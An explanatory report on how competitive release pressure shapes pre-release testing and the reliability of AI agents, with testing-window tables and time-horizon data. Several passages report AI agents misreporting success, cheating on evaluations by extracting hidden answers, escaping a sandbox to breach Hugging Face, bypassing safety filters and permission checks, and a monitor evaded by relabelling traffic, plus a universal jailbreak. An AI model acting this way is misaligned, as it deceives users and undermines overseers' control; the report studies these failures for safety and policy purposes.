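# Competitive release pressure and the deployment of AI agents before they are reliable

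## What release pressure and agent reliability mean

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as browsing websites, running code, editing files, sending messages or buying things. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies compete to sell agents to the same customers. Release pressure is the gain a developer expects from shipping sooner because a rival may ship first. Critics say this pressure leads developers to shorten testing and release agents before they work dependably. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

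The complaint combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that competition, rather than something else, causes developers to release agents earlier. The second is that developers under pressure put less total effort into reliability, rather than just postponing some of that work.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, or on an average try. Reliability is how consistently it does what the user asked, within the limits the user set, and truthfully reports what it did.

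Two imaginary agents show how agents with the same average score can differ in reliability. Agent A completes eight out of ten tasks every time and fails the other two every time. Agent B completes any of the ten tasks on 80% of tries, at random. On a test that runs each task once, both score about 80%. If each task gets five tries and only the best counts, B looks almost perfect, since it fails all five only once in about 3,000 cases. If all five tries must succeed, B passes a given task only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while A still completes its eight tasks. A customer can learn which tasks to give A, but has to check every result from B.

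Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among real models in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 models the same software tasks five times each. The models' scores were within seven points of one another when the best of five tries counted, but spread over 44 points when only tasks completed all five times counted.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted that practice to agents and split reliability into four parts:

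- consistency: the same task gives the same result when repeated;
- robustness: performance holds up when a tool fails or the user words the request differently;
- predictability: the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right;
- safety: failures are rare and their damage is bounded.

Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36, even though their average success rates are equal. For systems that act on the outside world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability, meaning how well things can return to normal after an error.

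Truthful reporting should be part of the definition of reliability because a user who is told that a task succeeded stops checking it. TechCentral.ie describes the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had e-mail accounts and file access. Some agents took destructive actions, and they often reported success when they had failed.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. A programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it can work with an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent may be unacceptable when it runs unattended, because its output then takes effect without review.

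### How small errors add up

If a task takes N independent steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step can turn a product that usually fails into one that usually works.

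The same arithmetic explains why a demonstration can mislead. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a ten-step demonstration nine times in ten but fails nearly two out of three 100-step jobs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the idea to working time, noting that an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's work.

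The formula does not exactly predict how real agents perform. Wan and colleagues tested it by joining up to 20 subtasks into a chain. Based on the success rates for separate subtasks, and assuming independence, 41% of the 20-part chains should have passed, but 74% did. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that handles the start of a job well tends to handle the remainder well too, so failures cluster in certain jobs instead of being spread evenly, as the formula assumes.

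One error can also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit, though hard tasks may account for some of that drop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, therefore treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not an established law. It predicts that most runs will end either well or badly derailed.

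An agent's reliability over a long task may depend most on whether it catches its mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error it carries, about 60% survive. An agent can therefore become much more reliable without making fewer initial mistakes.

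An agent can correct some errors, for example by rewriting a faulty file, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an e-mail. Restoring the agent to an earlier state may even make things worse, because the agent can then repeat a payment that has already gone through.

Published measurements do not establish how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works through a task. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same underlying curve whether the risk within each task falls, stays level or rises. The curves therefore cannot support the conclusion, drawn by some analysts, that agents become less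 likely to fail as they get further into a task. Testers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out how the risk changes, which takes time and money.

### Three meanings of "rushed"

People who call a release rushed may mean that the developer tested for less time, accepted worse results, or spent less on reliability overall. Each can happen without the others.

Suppose two firms each pay $1 million per week of testing. One tests for 12 weeks, launches, and spends $3 million on repairs over the following year, for a total of $15 million. Its rival tests for two weeks, launches, and spends $24 million on repairs, for a total of $26 million. The rival's agent may well be the better one by the end of the year, but its customers did much of the testing during the first months, and later repairs do not restore the files they lost.

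This second pattern is a launch-first release, in which the developer ships a product with known unsolved flaws and fixes them while people use it. Developers sometimes label such a product a "research preview", which tells users that it is unfinished in the developer's view. The label gives fair warning to people who sign up, but not to those who receive their automated e-mails.

A firm can lower its standard for release without shortening its tests. It could test for the full 12 weeks, learn that its agent deletes a wrong file once in 500 tasks, and ship it anyway, even though a year earlier it refused to ship anything worse than once in 5,000. Another firm, with better automated tests, might learn in two weeks what used to take it 12 and keep the same standard. A shorter testing window (the time from a tester's first access to a model until the end of testing or the release) is therefore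 evidence of haste only alongside some account of what the testers managed to do in it.

Outsiders learn about this mostly from the system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model before release. Cards can change after release. OpenAI corrected health-test values for its model GPT-6 Astra on September 22, 2026, weeks after the model came out. The testers may also have tested a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, which can differ from the version customers get.

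### Who pays when an agent fails

A developer deciding whether to test for another week weighs the failures that testing would prevent against the sales it might lose to rivals, and it counts only the failures that would harm the developer itself.

An agent failure that hurts customers usually hurts the developer too. If an agent books the wrong flight, the customer complains, asks for a refund and perhaps leaves, and competition makes leaving easier. In such cases, competition gives a developer a reason to take care as well as a reason to hurry. Economic models and data can help show which reason is stronger.

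External harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers, so the product's price does not reflect it. Axios's *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) mentions a trivial case, in which a stranger lost a place on a gym waitlist to an agent pursuing its user's goal. A serious case became public in July 2026. OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The breach happened during testing, so a longer testing period alone would not have protected Hugging Face, though a better-sealed sandbox might have.

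The law can shift such costs back to developers by making them pay damages. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well this works for AI, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that builds a product on the model, and the user.

A developer's calculation also misses or underweights rare, very large failures, even when customers are the victims. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 test tasks has a 90% chance of never seeing it. After launch, at a million tasks a day, it happens about ten times a day. A firm also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the worst outcomes matter less to its managers than to everyone else. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging over many harmless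 runs would hide a rare harmful one.

An agent that merely oversteps its task can do great damage if it holds the wrong permissions. It need not want anything for itself, unlike the systems in much writing on AI risk, which might seek power and resist control. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was awaiting a reply. It never changed the name back. This is a nuisance in a chat program, but the same carelessness would be far more serious in an agent that controlled a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

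Attackers can exploit the same obedience through prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, file or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI could cause even catastrophic harm without being hostile, and they treat competitive deployment as a separate pathway from misaligned goals. The distinction matters because an agent with no hidden aims can still be released with too many permissions and too little testing.

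### What would show that competition was the cause

The effect of competition on a release is the gap between the actual date and the date the same developer would have chosen without rivals. Nobody observes the second date, and developers have other reasons to ship early. They may need revenue, believe that the product is ready, or think that use teaches them more than testing does. OpenAI made this last argument in a document quoted by Wccftech, writing that the way to make the next system safe "is to learn from the current system". A developer that believed this would launch early even without rivals. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed the company's account of its own past caution. Fortune (2025) reported his objection that the document leaned towards releasing models unless the evidence of immediate danger was incontrovertible.

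The timing of releases alone is weak evidence of competitive pressure. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced model updates in the same week as OpenAI. Competition could explain this, but companies that update their products often will sometimes make announcements in the same week by chance. Companies also delay releases for reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

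Internal records would be much stronger evidence if they showed that a developer moved its launch date forward and cut planned tests after a rival's announcement, with no new test results to justify the change. Statements by staff also help, but they only show what people inside believed, and the speakers may have a grievance or a product to defend. Comparisons between developers could also help. If a competitor entered or left a market for its own reasons, and developers there changed their testing of similarly capable agents while developers elsewhere did not, competition would be the most likely explanation. Competition would be a poor explanation if developers without close rivals shipped equally flawed agents.

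Even good evidence of that kind would explain only the release date. To find out whether competition also lowered total spending on reliability, a researcher would need to know how much each developer spent on repairs after launch. System cards do not include that figure because they cover tests done before release.

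## How long agents are tested before release

Developers give a small group of independent organisations access to models before release so they can test them. These include METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, Apollo Research, which tests for deception, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. System cards and the testers' own reports sometimes show how long the testers had with a model before launch. These records and one newspaper investigation provide much of the public evidence for the charge that competition shortens testing.

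### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days with o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in the work described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources. They said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester's objection that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

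The newspaper's sources also criticised the tests themselves. A thorough check on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on specialist data to see how much harm it could do. This requires custom datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had done it only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints.

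OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI also said that o3's outside testers received final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

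The investigation's sources link shorter tests to competition with named rivals, though they may have been guessing at managers' motives. The headline comparison is also uneven, because six months appears to cover the whole GPT-4 testing programme, while "days" is the time some testers had with o3. METR worked on o3 for about three weeks.

The dispute about checkpoints matters because versions of the same model can differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version Anthropic gave its first outside users in April 2026 was much stronger. Anyone who relied on tests of the early checkpoint would have underestimated the later version.

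### Documented testing windows

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing as appropriate for most of the severe risks and test methods it covers. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, has a similar figure for substantially new systems.

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Michael Chen (writing as miclchen) collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had published. Chen researched it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks, and advises readers to verify the figures in the original sources. The table combines Chen's figures with METR's own statements and two figures from Anthropic's reports, cited in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The last row comes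 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | METR; Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week | Chen |
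| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | one week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | four weeks of access, three of work | METR; Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Chen |
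| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | Chen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |

OpenAI gave 15 days for o3 where METR gave three weeks. Both can be right if OpenAI counted working days.

Since September 2024, testing periods have been short and uneven, with no steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to about three weeks, then fell to two. For Anthropic's models, testing periods ranged from three working days for Opus 4.6 at the UK institute to ten for Mythos 5.1 at METR seven months later. Only GPT-5 reached the European yardstick, and only if the count starts on July 10, 2025, when METR got its first checkpoint, exactly four weeks before release. METR's evaluation took three weeks.

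Any case that testing time has declined depends on earlier releases. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch. For GPT-4o, its red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) started about ten weeks before the release in May 2024. Chen infers the ten weeks from the dates, and neither figure shows how long any one tester had. The figures may well not be comparable with METR's later testing windows, because a programme that follows a model through training lasts longer than one evaluator's access to a nearly finished version. If they are comparable, testing time fell sharply in the summer of 2024 and has stayed low. However, Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, across multiple checkpoints.

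The pattern does little to show whether competition is the cause. Testing windows could have stayed short because rivalry was already strong in 2024, or because developers kept offering evaluators the same amount of time out of habit.

Even the published figures overstate the time available for careful work. Chen warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing. Developers also need some of that time to act on the findings, and METR delivered its preliminary results on GPT-5 only six days before release.

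### What a short window gives up

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can try standard prompts, run public benchmarks and reuse old tools, but they usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build the software an agent needs for an unfamiliar task, or repeat a run that went wrong. As a result, they can miss a dangerous ability or overrate one.

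Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint.

Testers may also need time to fix a flawed test. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these numbers a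 robust measurement. It does not attribute the problem to a lack of time, but a short testing window leaves no room to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

Repairs to a model also need testing. After six hours of work, experts at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past its safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not properly test the final safeguards, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

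Longer testing periods also have drawbacks. Staff have to supervise the testers, the launch may slip, and a model may change so much over 20 business days that the testers evaluate a version customers never get. A developer could freeze the model before testing starts, but each week of testing would then delay the launch by a week, which is harder to accept under competitive pressure.

### How many clean runs are enough

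Suppose testers give an agent 300 tasks and it never deletes a file it should have kept. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

If an agent wrongly deletes no files in 300 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrong deletions is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer that runs this agent on a million tasks could therefore still face as many as 10,000 wrongly deleted files.

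Testers need 30,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, and 300,000 to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. If one of n runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 1.6%. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the result is a new model, and testers should start counting again.

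Developers do encounter failures this rare. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting helper agents with the checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. A test of 300 outputs would have had at most a 3% chance of catching one.

Calendar time does little to limit testing on short tasks, because a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. If each run lasts an hour, 300,000 runs would take one copy 34 years, but 10,000 copies would finish them in 30 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a fault that never appeared in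 54,000 representative tasks could still occur once in every 18,000.

Running extra copies of an agent does not make a long task shorter. If a task takes an agent three days, testers can fit at most four rounds of running it, fixing what went wrong and trying again into ten business days, even if the fixes take no time. Somebody also has to check the results. One person reading 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Testers can have another AI model read the transcripts, but then they have to find out how often that model is wrong.

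The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of what customers will ask for. A thousand flight bookings without an error are poor evidence of how well an agent will handle payroll. To get closer to real use, OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model and has the new model write the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts made this way, such as 8.6 breaches of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies from Sol. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. But replacing one reply in a chat is much easier than replaying a week of work in a company's live systems, where each action changes what the agent faces next.

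### Reasons for short windows besides competition

Developers now release models in smaller steps, and a small step may need less testing. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the threats it was studying, partly because it knew of no critical change in how OpenAI had built or trained the model, and it could rely on its earlier work on GPT-5. This reasoning is safer for dangerous capabilities than for reliability, because an update can make an agent more capable but less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it rarely did so.

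In 2025, OpenAI cited automation to explain its short testing periods, and its later figures lend this explanation some support. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This would take one A100 80 years, but 10,000 of them less than three days. OpenAI describes its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. If that is right, its total testing effort may have grown while outside testers still had little time. However, the search tested defenses against deliberate misuse, and it does not measure how often an agent fails at an honest request.

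Some long testing windows may also be missing from the public record. Chen could include only models with a published testing duration, and METR did not state in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol how long it had access. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but such arrangements give developers some influence over which details are published. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished windows are longer or shorter than the published ones.

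The windows also exclude the time a developer's own staff spend with a model. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself, and its staff used the model extensively before release. Developers rarely admit that less time with a model weakened their evidence, but Anthropic wrote that its evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 behaves as intended was somewhat weaker than its evidence for Mythos 5 had been in August, because Mythos 5.1 had seen less internal use. It did not think this significantly changed its overall confidence.

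Governments also affect the testing record. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. By October 11 the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The lack of a British test from those weeks is therefore poor evidence that a company rushed a release.

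The American request explains why British testers had to wait, but not why the companies launched before the wait was over. Anthropic had also declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A US official told Politico that the policy had applied to every new frontier model, so a similar request may have prompted that decision too. Yet the UK institute did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

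A government can also slow a launch that competition would otherwise speed up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, at the US government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and planned a general release in the following weeks.

### What outside testers look for

Evaluators used most of the testing windows in the table to look for dangerous capabilities. SecureBio examined whether GPT-5.5 could help with biological weapons. METR studied whether GPT-5 could pose certain catastrophic risks but did not assess whether it would behave as intended. METR used its ten business days with Mythos 5.1 for three tests of research ability: writing up an open-ended investigation, training a small language model as fast as possible on a budget, and judging conceptual arguments. A customer could not learn from these tests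 how often an agent will delete the wrong file or report work it has not done.

A short testing period also weakens evidence of reliability more than evidence of capability. One success can show that a model is able to break into a server, but showing that it almost never damages a user's data takes thousands of runs on tasks that resemble real work.

Developers do run such tests themselves. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI planted a user's edits in the files an agent was working on and checked whether the agent finished its task without overwriting them. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving the edits alone, but did equally well at leaving them alone while also completing the task. OpenAI had dropped the extra cautionary instructions that earlier models received in this test, because it wanted training to make the model careful. OpenAI also tested whether the models asked for confirmation before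 risky actions on a computer. In these cases the company that wants to launch the product also designs the test, runs it and decides whether the result is good enough. Doubling every testing period in the table would change this only if outside testers spent some of the extra time testing agents on ordinary work.

### Assessments not tied to a launch

Some evaluators have started to examine developers between launches. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such exercises, from February to March and from August to October 2026, alongside its evaluations of single models. It proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and assessing whether agents working inside the company could get away with serious harm. One reason to look beyond launches, according to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, is that further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour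 better instead of misbehaving less. Testers cannot detect this from a finished model without deep access to the developer's systems.

An embedded assessment provides that access. Independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, and can use its systems, question its staff and read its records much as an employee could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic and hide it from the monitoring. An evaluator with ordinary outside access to the model would have had little chance of finding this.

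METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the second assessment in July and August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised a team ongoing access, with desks and company laptops.

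Such work appeals to developers under release pressure because evaluators can do much of it while a model is still in training, without delaying the launch. Charnock and colleagues compare three arrangements. A fixed-length visit is easy to plan but may end before the evaluators have followed up what they found. A flexible visit lasts until they have answered their questions, so its cost is hard to predict. Charnock and colleagues prefer the third, a continuous presence like that of the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at every nuclear power plant, because AI companies change their systems so quickly that findings soon go out of date. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter, and they note that a developer free to choose the timing may invite evaluators when it expects a good result.

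When a review isn't tied to a launch, there is no obvious point at which a bad finding would stop a launch. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Their proposal also focuses on agents that developers use in-house. To learn how reliable customers' agents are, an embedded team would need the complaints, refund requests and incident logs that build up after release.

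## How reliable agents are when they ship

Anyone can buy access to a released model, and researchers have used that access to measure how large the reliability gap is in agents already on sale. They have also compared rival agents under the same conditions, which gives some indirect evidence on whether buyers reward reliability.

### Reliability and accuracy over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most direct comparison of reliability and capability. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The 165 tasks from GAIA require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier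 research had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each request five ways without changing its meaning, altered the format of the data the agent's tools returned, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was, and they had an AI model check whether the agents had broken any rules.

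Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, which makes their runs vary more. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a customer asked to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

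Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but that estimate doesn't show a user which tasks failed. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for successes and failures. The ability to report higher confidence on successful tasks than on failed ones generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

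The clearest progress was in safety. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations had low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The study's safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks, though most businesses would much prefer the first agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes this as a common problem with agents, since most of their failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

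The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and on a set of 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) per benchmark, and a better one might make the same model more dependable.

The overall score can also stay flat while an agent fails less often, because the score deliberately excludes accuracy. An agent that always solves the same two tasks out of ten is perfectly consistent. A successor that always solves the same eight gets the same consistency score, though it fails only a quarter as often. So the finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy does not mean that customers see as many failures as they did in 2024.

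### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons combine capability and reliability in one measure. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The table uses values from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

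| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

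The jobs that agents complete half the time are four to ten times as long as the jobs they complete 80% of the time. The high ratio for Opus 4.6 may be partly due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon (the length of job it completes half the time) runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

METR's file had no 80% figure for any later frontier model when Metavert read it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest 50% figure, which is up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. If the ratios in the table also hold for those tasks, the same models would succeed 80% of the time on jobs of roughly two and a half to six hours.

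Many buyers would want more than 80%. METR's curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/β), the 95% horizon is h divided by 19^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h divided by 99^(1/β). For Mythos Preview, β is about 0.8. Its horizon shrinks from 17.4 hours at 50% success to 27 minutes at 95% and three and a half minutes at 99%.

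The last two figures are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. But it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the two it measures, which have followed very similar trends.

That similarity complicates the claim that reliability has fallen behind. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has stayed roughly constant, so an agent working at the edge of its ability is no more reliable than its predecessors were at theirs. But agents have quickly become more reliable on tasks of a fixed length. METR's curves imply that Opus 4.5 failed about 23% of one-hour tasks and that Mythos Preview, five months later, failed about 9%. Customers benefit from that progress if they keep assigning the same work, but they may see no fewer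 failures if they give each new model longer tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between runs on the remaining third.

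Other researchers have questioned how precise the horizons are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A small gain in skill could therefore move a horizon a long way within that range, which makes the extrapolated 95% and 99% figures especially fragile. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had systematically misjudged how long people take. An error that affected all tasks by the same factor would not change the ratios in the table.

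Cheating is a bigger problem on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. An agent that cheats on a test like this would probably also mislead a customer about finished work.

### From test tasks to paid work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs are messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

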